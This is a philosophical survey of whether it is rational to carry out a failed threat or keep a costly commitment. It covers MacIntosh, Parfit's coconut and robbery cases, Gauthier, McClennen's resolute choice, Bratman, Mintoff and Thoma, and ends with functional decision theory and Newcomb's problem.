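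A person who keeps a successful assurance has the consolation of being better off than if she had never given it, while someone who carries out a failed threat has none. MacIntosh accepts this difference but doubts that it matters so much, since both agents knowingly give up an advantage that they could have by breaking the commitment. In the comparison of the toxin with the threat, the drinker and the retaliator each give up 10. If a rational person can do this after a success, it is hard to see why a failure should make it impossible. MacIntosh regards the choice between Gauthier's two theories as a close call if it rests on intuition alone.

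MacIntosh argues that the revised theory should be rejected because it is incoherent. Suppose the defender could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. Refusing would leave her with a payoff of −50, so under the theory she should go ahead. But the brainwashing would give her an intention that is irrational under the theory, so he argues that the theory also implies she should refuse.

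This argument is weaker than the one about reversion. On MacIntosh's own description, the brainwashing would give the defender desires that made her new intention rational even by Gauthier's standard, so Gauthier might not have to condemn it. The argument also assumes that any act that produces an irrational intention is itself irrational. Lewis judged forming an intention and acting on it separately, so he would have no reason to accept that.

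### Changing the aim first

MacIntosh's remedy is his earlier proposal about revising preferences, which he now applies to assurances as well as threats. The standard theory judges acts first, Gauthier's first theory judges intentions first, and Gauthier's second judges each intention together with the act that would fulfil it. MacIntosh starts with the agent's preferences, and judges intentions and acts by the preferences the agent has after revising them.

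The farmer would therefore come to care more about returning her neighbour's help than about the trouble of doing so. She could then sincerely assure him that she would help, and when her turn came, she would want to help more than anything else. After he had helped her, she would have no reason to go back to her old aims, because doing so would be a loss by her new ones. The defender could make her threat sincerely by changing her aims in the same way. Since each act serves the aims that the agent has when she does it, MacIntosh claims that she never knowingly acts against her own interests.

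Kavka thought the defender would need something like a re-education programme to change her values. MacIntosh denies that a fully rational person would need a programme, a hypnotist or a pill. Such a person comes to want what she sees would bring about an end she desires, and her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. In his view, her desires would change just as automatically once she saw that new ones would serve the old ones better. He thinks someone whose desires did not respond this way would be to that extent irrational.

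The comparison with wanting the means to an end is inexact, because someone who starts to want a train ticket in order to visit her sister still wants to visit her, whereas the defender has to stop ranking the least harm first for the case in which her threat fails. MacIntosh accepts this even when the original aim is a moral one. He argues that there is no aim a rational person must always keep, because for any aim one can imagine circumstances in which giving it up would advance it. But retaliating still leaves the defender 10 worse off by her original values. On MacIntosh's theory, retaliation is rational because she adopts new values before she makes the threat, and by those values the loss no longer counts against retaliating.

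## Parfit's cases of useful dispositions and harmful acts

Derek Parfit agrees with MacIntosh that people can have good reason to change themselves so that they will carry out a threat or keep a promise, but he denies that the change makes the later act rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the term "rational irrationality" for cases in which an agent rationally acquires a disposition and then acts irrationally when she acts on it. Lewis reaches a similar pair of verdicts on the defender, but Parfit supports his view with cases in which acting on a useful disposition is plainly disastrous.

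Parfit argues against the claim that such acts are rational in self-interested terms, so he starts from the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever will make his own life go best. Here it can be treated as the act-by-act view with self-interest as the aim. A person who always did what was best for himself might still have a worse life than someone with other motives. Parfit imagines Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and believes that this is irrational because it is worse for her. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would go worse. Kate can therefore call her overwork irrational without calling herself irrational, because it would be irrational to get rid of the desire that causes it.

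### A threat over a coconut

Suppose someone says that he will do something unless another person complies. Parfit calls this a warning if doing it would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats. A threat-ignorer never gives in to threats, even when she knows that refusing will be worse for her.

Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One of them, the bomber, becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that will destroy the island unless he regularly dials a secret number, so the other person would gain nothing by killing him. He forces her to work for him by threatening to set it off. The only limit on his power is that he must leave her life worth living, since otherwise she would have no reason to give in. She frees herself by becoming a threat-ignorer and letting him see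 it, because he would now only lose by threatening her. But he forgets for a moment that she has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut she has just picked. She refuses, and he sets off the bomb.

Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the captive, slavery 5 and death 0. Becoming a threat-ignorer had the higher expected value as long as the chance of a fatal threat was under 95 per cent, so she was right to change. But once the bomber has made the threat, giving up the coconut is worth at least 5 to her and refusing is worth 0. Parfit concludes that refusing is irrational. He returned to the case, under the name Your Fatal Threat, in a reply to Gauthier, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

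The bomber is in much the same position as the defender. His disposition brought him a servant, but when she refuses, he has to choose between losing a coconut and dying. On Parfit's view, it may have been rational for him to become a threat-fulfiller, but it is irrational for him to set off the bomb. If acts were rational whenever they came from a rationally acquired disposition, both the bomber and the defender would be acting rationally even though they would die over a coconut.

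How useful these dispositions are depends on what other people are like. In an appendix to the 1984 book, Parfit considers a population in which nobody can deceive anyone. A threat-fulfiller gains most if nobody ignores threats, while a threat-ignorer only avoids losses that threat-fulfillers would otherwise impose on her. Each person could benefit from acquiring both dispositions, whatever the others did, yet everyone could be worse off if they all did, because threats would then be useless and an occasional foolish one would still end in disaster. Trustworthiness is different, since everyone gains if everyone keeps agreements. Parfit allows that some threats are defensive. Weak countries with weapons that could destroy both sides might protect themselves from strong ones by becoming threat-fulfillers, and he suggests this may be partly why General Gallois welcomed nuclear proliferation.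 But strong countries could remove this protection by becoming threat-ignorers.

### Three versions of Gauthier's principle

Gauthier needs a principle that connects the value of a disposition with the rationality of acting on it. Parfit considers three, each of which states when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- *Expected benefit:* one acquired it because one reasonably believed that doing so would make one's life go better.
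- *Overall benefit:* one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
- *Present benefit:* one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

The table shows what they imply for the captive and for someone who could secretly break a promise.

| Case | Expected benefit | Overall benefit | Present benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coconut threat | Refuse | Need not refuse | Need not refuse |
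| The same, but the disposition once saved her life | Refuse | Refuse | Need not refuse |
| The same, and rescuers have now landed | Refuse | Refuse | Need not refuse |
| A promise she could break in secret | Keep it | Keep it | Break it |

Under the expected-benefit principle, the captive should refuse, because she had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this, replying "We are unmoved". He later adopted the overall-benefit principle, which underlies his revised test for keeping a commitment. Because the threat is fatal, the captive has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer has made her life go worse, so she may hand over the coconut. Similarly, the defender need not retaliate once her threat has failed.

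Parfit then supposes the captive knows that if she had not become a threat-ignorer, she would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. If the time she has gained is worth more than what she will now lose, becoming a threat-ignorer has made her life go better even if it kills her today. By the overall-benefit principle, she should refuse. Parfit sees some appeal in the idea that a person who has gained from being trustworthy should stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. But he sees no reason to remain a threat-ignorer at the cost of one's life merely because the disposition once saved it.

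A similar history would change the verdict on the defender. Suppose her readiness to retaliate prevented an attack ten years ago but has failed to prevent one today. If she retaliates, her losses over the ten years come to 110. Without the disposition she would have lost 200, 100 in each attack, so she has gained from it overall and should retaliate. Yet if she refrains she will lose only 100, and nothing she does now can affect the attack she already prevented. Gauthier's firm is in the same position when it fights a price war with one rival because its policy has deterred nine others. Anyone who thinks the captive should give up the coconut has reason to think the firm should avoid the price war.

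Since slavery was hardly better than death, the captive might lose little by refusing. Parfit therefore adds that a rescue party has just landed. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free, so she now loses 100 by refusing, instead of 5. Even by Gauthier's standard, it would be rational for her to try to lose her disposition, since people do better if they tend to lose dispositions that have become disastrous. Parfit asks how it could be irrational to keep the disposition and still rational to act on it.

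Perhaps she should have been disposed to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. But Gauthier himself pointed out that she might reasonably have expected any exception to make the disposition less useful. The bomber could have kept a captive who made this exception, because he threatened only disasters. If people who ignore threats may make this exception, Parfit adds, trustworthy people must be allowed similar ones, which would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises.

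The present-benefit principle avoids all these results. Once the bomber has made his threat, being a threat-ignorer only harms the captive, so under the principle she has no reason to refuse. But the farmer also has no reason to return her neighbour's help. Being trustworthy benefited her when she needed his help, but when her turn comes it would only mean more work for her. She would then be better off being self-interested, if only for long enough to break her word, and under the principle it would be rational to act on that disposition. Parfit allows that trustworthiness may still benefit someone who is negotiating a new agreement while keeping an old one, but often there is no such overlap. He had made the same point about promises in a note to the 1984 book. Vorobej's objection about the defender after an attack has the same structure.

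Gauthier might answer that a trustworthy person cannot drop her disposition, so it makes no sense to tell her to. Parfit replies with a captive who sees that she should give up the coconut but cannot bring herself to do it. Her inability may exempt her from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make her refusal rational. People's desires and dispositions may cause everything they do, and if that cleared an act of the charge of irrationality, nobody could ever act irrationally.

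The overall-benefit principle is the most attractive of the three for Gauthier, but it does not explain why keeping promises seems different from ignoring threats. The farmer and the captive whose life was saved have both gained from a disposition that now harms them, so the principle treats them alike. The difference may be that the farmer would wrong her neighbour, who has done his part, if she did not do hers, whereas the captive would wrong nobody by handing over a coconut. Gauthier cannot appeal to this difference, because he wants to show that keeping agreements is rational without assuming that people have moral reasons to keep them.

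### A drug against robbery

The other main case takes its name from Schelling. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. If the owner opens it, the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If he refuses, the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious. The owner remembers reading Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work, and the robber has less reason to fear that the owner will report the car, so he flees.

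Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory it is rational for the father to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational. While the robber is in the house, it would also be irrational for the father to bring himself back to his senses. The case is therefore a counterexample to the principle that if it would be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational.

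Gauthier replied that the father's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber sees the father take the drug and already knows what it does. The father's acts now have no good effects, but while the robber is still there, the father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational because they result from a disposition that benefits the father overall. Parfit objects that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, but the father is trying to frustrate his.

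Gauthier's other defence was that "rationality" is a technical term here, so it does not matter if the verdict sounds odd. But he also said the case shows that some ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken. Parfit points out that it could show this only if Gauthier was using the word in its ordinary sense.

Gauthier could improve his principle by limiting it to dispositions that work through an agent's own deliberation. It would then no longer cover the drugged father, who reasons backwards from his aims. The limitation wouldn't help with the coconut case, because the captive can think clearly about what she is doing. The defender can too, which makes the coconut case the closer parallel to deterrence.

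A defender could also take a drug that would make her certain to retaliate, and this might be worthwhile, as Kavka's re-education programme might be. On Parfit's view, her retaliation would be as irrational as burning the manuscripts. The father's drug, however, works only against a robber who decides on each act separately, because shooting a child would not open the safe once the father could not respond to threats. A robber who always carried out his threats would shoot anyway, so the drug would not save the children. Similarly, the defender's threat works only against attackers who give in to threats they believe.

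### Useful beliefs and true ones

Gauthier also defends his theory by arguing that people will do better if they accept it. The earliest version of this argument started from the Self-interest Theory. According to that theory, it is rational to acquire whatever beliefs will make one's life go best. Believing Gauthier's theory would do this, because other people would trust one's promises. Gauthier inferred that it is rational to believe his theory, and concluded that the theory is true.

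Parfit reports an objection suggested by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. According to the Self-interest Theory, it is irrational to keep a promise when breaking it would be better for oneself, but according to Gauthier's theory, it can be rational. So if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it would be rational to believe according to that theory. The argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory in either case.

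This refutes the original argument, but Gauthier later dropped it and argued directly that people should accept his theory because they would benefit from doing so. Parfit replies that there are two kinds of reason for a belief. Epistemic reasons are facts that make the belief likely to be true, and practical reasons are facts about the good that having it would do. Gauthier gives only practical reasons, which do not bear on whether the belief is true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for beliefs about rationality, and agreed that it would then be rational to hold false ones. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Parfit adds that different people might benefit from believing contradictory theories, which could not all be true.

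Without a further premise, the argument shows at most that it would be useful to believe Gauthier's theory. Parfit thinks Gauthier would then have to give up his main aim, because he could no longer claim that it is rational to act morally, only that believing so is a useful illusion. A defender who believed that retaliation is rational would be just as safe if her belief were false.

She might also find the belief hard to acquire. In his 1984 discussion, Parfit draws a comparison with a man who learns that he is dying and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the arrangement, because he could not keep the belief if he remembered how he got it. A defender who accepted Gauthier's theory only because accepting it would protect her would have the same difficulty.

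### Whether retaliation is a means or a side effect

Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy, as Lewis did, and reject the acts it requires. Parfit denies that the policy requires them. Nobody retaliates if deterrence succeeds, so retaliation cannot be necessary to its success. Harmful acts are also unnecessary to the success of policies that do lead to them. The father needed to be in a drugged state, but he did not need to burn his manuscripts. Parfit argues that if such acts were necessary to the success of a policy that was good for the agent, they could not be bad for him. He considers them unwelcome side effects of the disposition.

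The defender likewise gains from being ready to retaliate, not from retaliating. Someone who approves of the policy can say that she should be a person who would retaliate, meaning only that this is better for her. Parfit thinks it is consistent to add that her retaliation would be irrational, just as a patient can be right to take a medicine that makes her sick without having any reason to want to be sick.

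The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because sickness happens to the patient whereas the defender chooses to retaliate. The distinction still answers Gauthier's charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't establish that retaliation is irrational. That depends on whether the benefits of a disposition can give someone a reason to act on it, as Gauthier claims and Parfit denies.

### Whether a theory of rationality may defeat its own aim

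Gauthier's strongest reply is about what theories of deliberation are for. In *Assure and Threaten*, he answers an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. The objector thinks it is irrational for the farmer to return her neighbour's help but rational for her to convince herself otherwise, because she could then give a sincere assurance. Gauthier finds this much odder than advising people to use rules of thumb. Rules of thumb help people who reason badly, whereas the objector would tell even a perfect reasoner to avoid reasoning correctly, because reasoning correctly would leave her worse off.

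Gauthier thinks the objector treats action too much like belief. A belief can be judged by whether it is true, however the person came to hold it. The objector assumes that an act can similarly be judged by whether it makes one's life go best from that moment. Gauthier denies that acts have any such independent standard. He holds that an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible. A way of deliberating affects one's life through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as through the acts it recommends. Gauthier claims only that it is a mistake to regard rational deliberation as self-defeating if there is an account on which it isn't, not that the objector contradicts himself.

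Parfit argued in 1984 that the Self-interest Theory does not fail on its own terms when always acting self-interestedly makes someone's life go worse. By that theory, she should acquire a better disposition if she can. If she doesn't, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient dies after refusing advice to move to a healthier climate. It might even be rational, by the Self-interest Theory, for everyone to stop believing it, but Parfit thinks it could still be the best theory. He sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is simpler, though it is natural to hope so.

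Gauthier also thought his theory was better because it avoids some cases in which being rational is a curse. He conceded that no theory could prevent rational belief from being a curse if someone rewarded irrational belief. Parfit replies that a theory could easily prevent this by counting any reasoning as rational if it benefited the reasoner. That would be a worse theory, so avoiding the curse is not in itself a merit.

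This reply shows that a theory is not correct merely because those who follow it prosper, but it does not refute Gauthier's account of deliberation. Gauthier can say that ways of deliberating exist to serve the agent's aims, so their usefulness makes them rational, without saying that every useful belief about rationality is true. He would then need a reason to count what the farmer gains from her neighbour but not the demon's reward. He could point out that the neighbour responds to what the farmer will do, while the demon rewards a belief whatever she does. But the bomber also responds to what the captive will do, so Gauthier would still have to tell the captive to die for a coconut after the rescuers have landed.

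Gauthier's own theory does not fully meet his standard either. In a note, he says that perhaps he should claim only to minimize the self-defeating effect that comes from judging a course of action at different times. The effect remains for a defender with a single enemy, because under his revised test it could be rational for her to take a drug that would make her retaliate but irrational for her to retaliate if the attack came. Parfit observes that once Gauthier gave up the expected-benefit principle, he could no longer infer that acting on a disposition is rational because acquiring it was.

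## Resolute choice and carrying out a plan because one adopted it

Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether the benefits of a disposition can justify the acts that come from it. Edward McClennen, who formulated the principle of separability, considers plans instead. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* he argues that someone who had good reason to adopt a plan can rationally complete it because she adopted it, even if she would not choose the rest of it were she deciding anew. He calls this resolute choice.

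### Three ways of treating a plan

A resolute defender makes the threat and carries it out if the attack comes. A myopic defender makes the threat but does not carry it out, and a sophisticated defender makes no threat.

Verbeek sets out three conditions that McClennen thought a rational plan might have to meet. The first is separability, and the second is dynamic consistency, which means that a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable at every later stage unless something unforeseen happens. The third is that the agent should plan for the same result whether she settles everything in one choice or in several. Someone with stable preferences can meet all three when nobody else is responding to her. The defender's preferences are stable, but the attacker responds to what he expects her to do, so she must give up one of the three.

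| Chooser | What the defender does | Condition she gives up | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Threatens, then refrains | Dynamic consistency | −50 |
| Sophisticated | Makes no threat | Same result in one choice or several | −50 |
| Resolute | Threatens, then retaliates | Separability | −5.5 |

If the defender could choose her whole plan at once, she would choose to threaten and to retaliate if the threat failed. The sophisticated defender doesn't achieve this result only because she has to choose in stages.

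### Resolve without a device

Unlike someone who precommits, a resolute chooser leaves the later option open and doesn't take it. McClennen argues in "The feasibility of resolute choice", a chapter of his 1990 book, that this can save her money. In some situations a sophisticated chooser will pay someone a modest fee to act for him, although he would do better, whatever happened, by acting for himself.

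Suppose, contrary to the example's stipulations, that a contractor offers to retaliate on the defender's behalf for a fee of 5. A sophisticated defender accepts, and her expected utility is −10.5. A resolute defender would retaliate herself if attacked, so she doesn't need the contractor and is 5 better off whether or not the attack comes.

Critics reply that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute will end up behaving like a myopic chooser. If so, resolute choice has no real advantage, because only plans that the agent can complete are worth comparing. The critics' claim is doubtful as applied to people in general, since many keep resolutions they would rather drop. If the critics mean only rational people, they are assuming that such people choose at each point as if they were starting afresh, which McClennen denies.

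Resolute choice also differs from Gauthier's constrained maximization, although both lead people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's cooperator acts against her own utility because of a disposition that was worth acquiring. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, says it may be misleading to call his agent a constrained maximizer, because the agent never acts against his preferences at the time among the available actions. His preference for an action depends partly on the plan it belongs to, so he can prefer to cooperate with a partner who has trusted him, even though he would rank the outcome of defecting higher on its own. Most theorists regard such context-dependent preferences as irrational, but McClennen suggests that they are sometimes useful and therefore rational.

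### What the later self gains

A plan may be useful to adopt, but that doesn't explain why the agent should carry it out later, when she would rather do something else. McClennen answers that her later self often has an incentive too. Adrian Piper illustrates this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. When she makes her plan, she values keeping to the diet at 5, having her dentist wire her jaw shut at 4, and abandoning the diet at 1. When she is hungry, she values them at 3, 1 and 5. If she thought she would give up, she would have her jaw wired. So when she is hungry, she can see that keeping to the diet, at 3, is better than having her jaw wired, at 1, which is what would otherwise have happened.

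The agent must therefore be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. More exactly, as Thoma (2017) explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, McClennen thinks resolve is worthwhile when it makes possible a course of action that the agent judges, at every point, to be at least as good as what she would get by sophisticated choice. In Thoma's example, someone wants to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break and then go back to work. Once she has watched it, she will want to watch another, and afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing. Yet at all three times she prefers one episode to none, so by McClennen's condition she should watch one and stop.

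Levy notes that McClennen also described the toxin puzzle as a problem of coordination within one person. The woman who drinks the toxin is still better off than if she had never formed the intention to drink it, so her later self has also gained, and the condition supports drinking.

### The self whose threat has failed

The resolute defender's prospect is −5.5, against −50 for a sophisticated defender, who makes no threat, so her earlier self gains from the resolve. If the attack comes and she retaliates, her later self is at −110, while the sophisticated defender would be at −100 after the same attack. The later self has received nothing in exchange for the extra loss of 10, so the condition that supports Irene's diet does not support retaliation. Gauthier's revised test does not support it either.

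The verdict changes if the contractor is available. If the defender had lacked resolve, she would have paid him, and the attack would have left her at −115. By retaliating herself she ends at −110, so resolve is better for her at every point, as it is for Irene. McClennen's condition would therefore support retaliation by a defender who had turned down the contractor, but not by one with the same values, facing the same attack, who never had the offer. It is hard to see why an offer she didn't take up should matter so much once the attack has come. A critic could raise the same doubt about Irene, whose chance to have her jaw wired has passed by the time she is hungry.

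Where there is no contractor, a defence of retaliation would have to weigh the defender's possible selves together. Earlier, she faced one of a hundred possible attackers, with a possible self for each. Forty-five of these selves gain 100 each from the resolve because it deters their attacker. Five lose 10 each, and the other fifty are at peace either way. The total gain is 4,450, or an average of 44.5 per self, which raises the average payoff from −50 to −5.5.

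Before the attack, there is nothing odd about adding these up, since expected utility does the same thing with probabilities as weights. After the attack, the defender knows that she is one of the selves whose attacker has struck, and that the forty-five will never exist and so cannot repay her. Irene's earlier and later selves, by contrast, both exist and share in one life. McClennen requires every self to gain, so his condition doesn't allow some possible selves to lose for the sake of others. A principle that did allow this would need its own defence and would be close to the view of deterrence that Gauthier gave up in 1994.

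Thoma doubts that McClennen's argument works even for selves who all exist at some time. If the selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the resolution. Thoma compares her to a farmer who takes a break from harvesting and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the field unasked. Returning the favour might be nice, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't. If the selves are instead stages of one person, she has changed her mind, and people don't usually owe anything to preferences they have dropped. For the argument to succeed, the later self would have to be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences simply replace the old ones, and Thoma doesn't see how she could be both.

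The defender avoids part of this objection because she made the threat herself and her preferences have not changed. But she has new information, and it counts against retaliating.

McClennen resisted separating resolute choice from practical advantage. Piper thinks the two can be separated, so that an agent may be right to act on her resolve even when doing so does not maximize her utility. On that view, the defender might be right to retaliate simply because she had resolved to. But McClennen justified resolute choice to the later self by pointing to what she had gained, and if she had gained nothing, he would need to give her another reason.

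### Whether one would regret giving up the plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that people should sometimes stick to a plan against their present preferences, but for a forward-looking reason. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999) starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in as they go, and carry them out when the time comes. This lets them organize their own activities and coordinate with others. Plans can do this only if they are fairly stable, which raises the question of when someone should keep to a plan she would now rather abandon.

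According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive because it leaves people unable to respond to a new ranking of their options. He thinks sophisticated choice, in contrast, cannot explain why people should sometimes keep to an intention despite their present ranking. His alternative is a no-regret condition. The agent asks how she will see the matter when the plan is over, and if she would then regret having given up, she has reason to follow through.

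For the television viewer, the condition favours stopping after one episode, because she will soon regret watching more. It does not favour drinking the toxin, because if the woman doesn't drink, she will have the million, no illness and nothing to regret. The defender won't regret refraining either, because it leaves her at −100 instead of −110. She may regret that her threat failed or that she wasn't better protected, but neither means she regrets not retaliating.

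| Case | Act-by-act view | McClennen's condition | Bratman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode or two | Watch the second | Stop after one | Stop after one |
| Toxin, after payment | Do not drink | Drink | Do not drink |
| Single failed threat | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |

The three views disagree about temptation and the toxin puzzle but agree about the failed threat, so a defender who accepts any of them again gets −50.

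One can ask why a later regret should count for someone who doesn't yet feel it. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) reports that Bratman first appealed to the practical need for stable intentions and later to a broader account of which attitudes have the authority to speak for the agent. Hinchman would replace ordinary regret with regret at having trusted one's own intention. His *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes three standpoints, those of the self who intends, the self who acts, and a later self who looks back on how the other two are related. His view seems to give retaliation no more support than Bratman's. A defender who killed people to no purpose, because of an intention meant only to prevent the attack, could well look back and wonder how she had trusted that intention.

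### Whether a resolve can bind and still be voluntary

Resolute choice also faces a dilemma that MacIntosh raised against Gauthier in *Two Gauthiers?*. He was writing about the disposition to cooperate, but the same dilemma arises for a resolve to retaliate. If the defender can revoke her resolve, it is rational to do so once it can no longer deter anyone. If she cannot revoke it, it works like a reflex or a compulsion implanted by hypnosis, so she does not retaliate voluntarily, and MacIntosh argues that she has only arranged to behave irrationally.

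Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible*, replied that a person can be bound both rationally and voluntarily, given a kind of account of rational intention that other philosophers had come to favour for independent reasons. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that someone might make up her mind so firmly that she could not do otherwise. Sobel compares her to a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove to make sure she doesn't answer the door, except that this person would do it "all in her head".

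Mintoff objects that such a state would not be an intention. Drawing on Bratman, he says that an intention is a favourable attitude that controls what a person does and from which she reasons about means. She also tends to keep it without reconsidering, though she can reconsider if she learns something relevant. The handcuffed woman, by contrast, may want above all to open the door. She cannot reconsider, and she doesn't reason from the handcuffs to ways of staying where she is.

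This allows a position between the two sides of the dilemma, because an intention can be settled without being irrevocable. Suppose someone accepts thirty dollars in advance to mow a neighbour's lawn for ten weeks while he is away. She could stop at any time, but people wouldn't normally call her irrational if she carried on because she had decided to. The defender might likewise retaliate without reconsidering a decision she had made with the possibility of attack in mind.

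MacIntosh rejects this possibility in *Retaliation Rationalized*. He argues that after an attack, the defender has every reason to reflect, because doing so would change her mind and prevent pointless harm. If she has made herself insensitive to such thoughts, she is no longer choosing freely and with full information. His objection is stronger for retaliation than for the lawn example, where stopping to think each week would at most save someone an hour's work she had already been paid for.

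Intentions might also give people reasons indirectly. Mintoff takes three ways from Bratman, who mentions them without endorsing them:

- The agent may want to stick to her decisions. The defender has no such desire, or the figure of −110 would already reflect it.
- She may treat her intention as evidence that she will do the act, and take it for granted in her other plans. Expecting to retaliate is not a reason to retaliate.
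- She may treat it as evidence that her other reasons favour the act. This is sensible when she formed the intention because the act seemed worth doing. The defender formed hers for its effect on the attacker, so it tells her nothing about the merits of retaliating.

Mintoff argues that indirect accounts of this kind fail, as do various versions of the idea that an intention works by removing the alternatives. He concludes that philosophers should look closely at the view that intentions are reasons in their own right, a view Sobel compared to magic. His example is Gauthier's revised theory, which supports mowing by the paid mower but not retaliation by the defender. So even if Mintoff is right that a rational person can bind herself voluntarily, the defender may still have no reason to retaliate.

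### Whether resolve is a change of preference

A sceptic may say that nobody acts resolutely against her preferences, because whatever she does shows what she prefers. Verbeek (2007) attributes this idea to the social theorist Jon Elster, who holds that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. On this definition, a defender who retaliates prefers retaliating. Elster therefore recommends that people who expect to waver use commitment devices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

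The definition settles the matter only by ruling out the question of whether someone chose well by her own preferences. As Thoma points out, if a preference is merely a disposition to choose, the standard for judging choices has to come from somewhere else. In the example, −110 and −100 represent how much the defender minds each outcome, and she could choose the one she minds more.

McClennen accepts part of the sceptic's point, since his resolute agent prefers to carry out the plan when the time comes to act. But that preference can be understood in two ways. The defender may care about completing her plan for its own sake. If she values that at more than 10, she has changed her values, as MacIntosh recommends, and doesn't need a theory of resolute choice. Alternatively, she may care only about the original outcomes and prefer to retaliate because having that preference is useful to her.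 It was useful before the attack, but afterward it only makes her 10 worse off.

Thoma asks which preferences should set the standard when someone chooses over time. Theorists usually judge a choice by the agent's preferences among outcomes when she makes it. By that standard, the television viewer's best way of deliberating before the first episode is one that makes her stop after it. Once the episode ends, she would prefer a way of deliberating that allowed her this one exception, so she can no longer justify stopping by appeal to the best way of deliberating. Thoma suggests that such a person may have wanted the same thing all along, and that temptation has only confused her about it. If so, stopping serves her real aims and needs no special theory to justify it.

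The defender's aims are the same before and after the attack, so she does not face the problem of a shifting standard. But while the viewer's underlying aims support her plan at every stage, the defender's support making the threat and then count against carrying it out. Thoma explains temptation as the result of clouded judgment, but nothing has clouded the defender's judgment, and any anger she feels would tempt her to carry out the threat.

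Thoma allows that a person's deeper concerns might fit more than one ranking equally well. Such a person may have reason to settle on one ranking and stick to it, to avoid an outcome that is worse on all of them. Suppose the defender's concerns left it open whether answering an attack was worth 15 to her or nothing. If she settled on 15 beforehand, she would prefer retaliating to refraining, and she could make the threat sincerely. After an attack, she could either retaliate or switch to the other ranking and refrain, without betraying anything she cared about. Thoma is not sure that several rankings can coherently be equally correct, and the original example excludes this possibility by fixing the cost of retaliating at 10.

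## Acting as one would have committed oneself to act

On McClennen's account, a defender can rationally retaliate only if she adopted a plan to do so and her later self gains from keeping to it. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless choice require neither condition. On both theories, she should retaliate if being a defender who retaliates was the better prospect before the attack, provided that the attacker's forecast depended on how she would choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out FDT at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it to academic philosophers.

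### Parfit's hitchhiker

A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will then withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she reaches the city, should she pay?

Once there, she can only lose by paying, so on the act-by-act view she keeps the money. In the desert she can foresee this, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Suppose the driver misjudges 1% of people who would pay and 1% of people who would not. Someone who would pay then has an expected loss of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Someone who would not pay survives only if the driver makes a mistake, so her expected loss is $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000).

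Under Gauthier's revised test, she should pay, just as the farmer should return her neighbour's help. FDT also implies that she should pay, but its reasoning does not depend on how things turned out.

### What changes when a choice changes

The act-by-act view has two versions. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks it by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Neither favours paying, because the hitchhiker knows that she is already in the city. Paying would cause nothing good, and learning that she had paid would be bad news.

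The two versions disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the expected payoff given that choice is $990,000, compared with $11,000 given the choice to take both.

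EDT does less well in another case. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence that one has the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining, even though abstaining cannot remove the lesion, while CDT recommends smoking.

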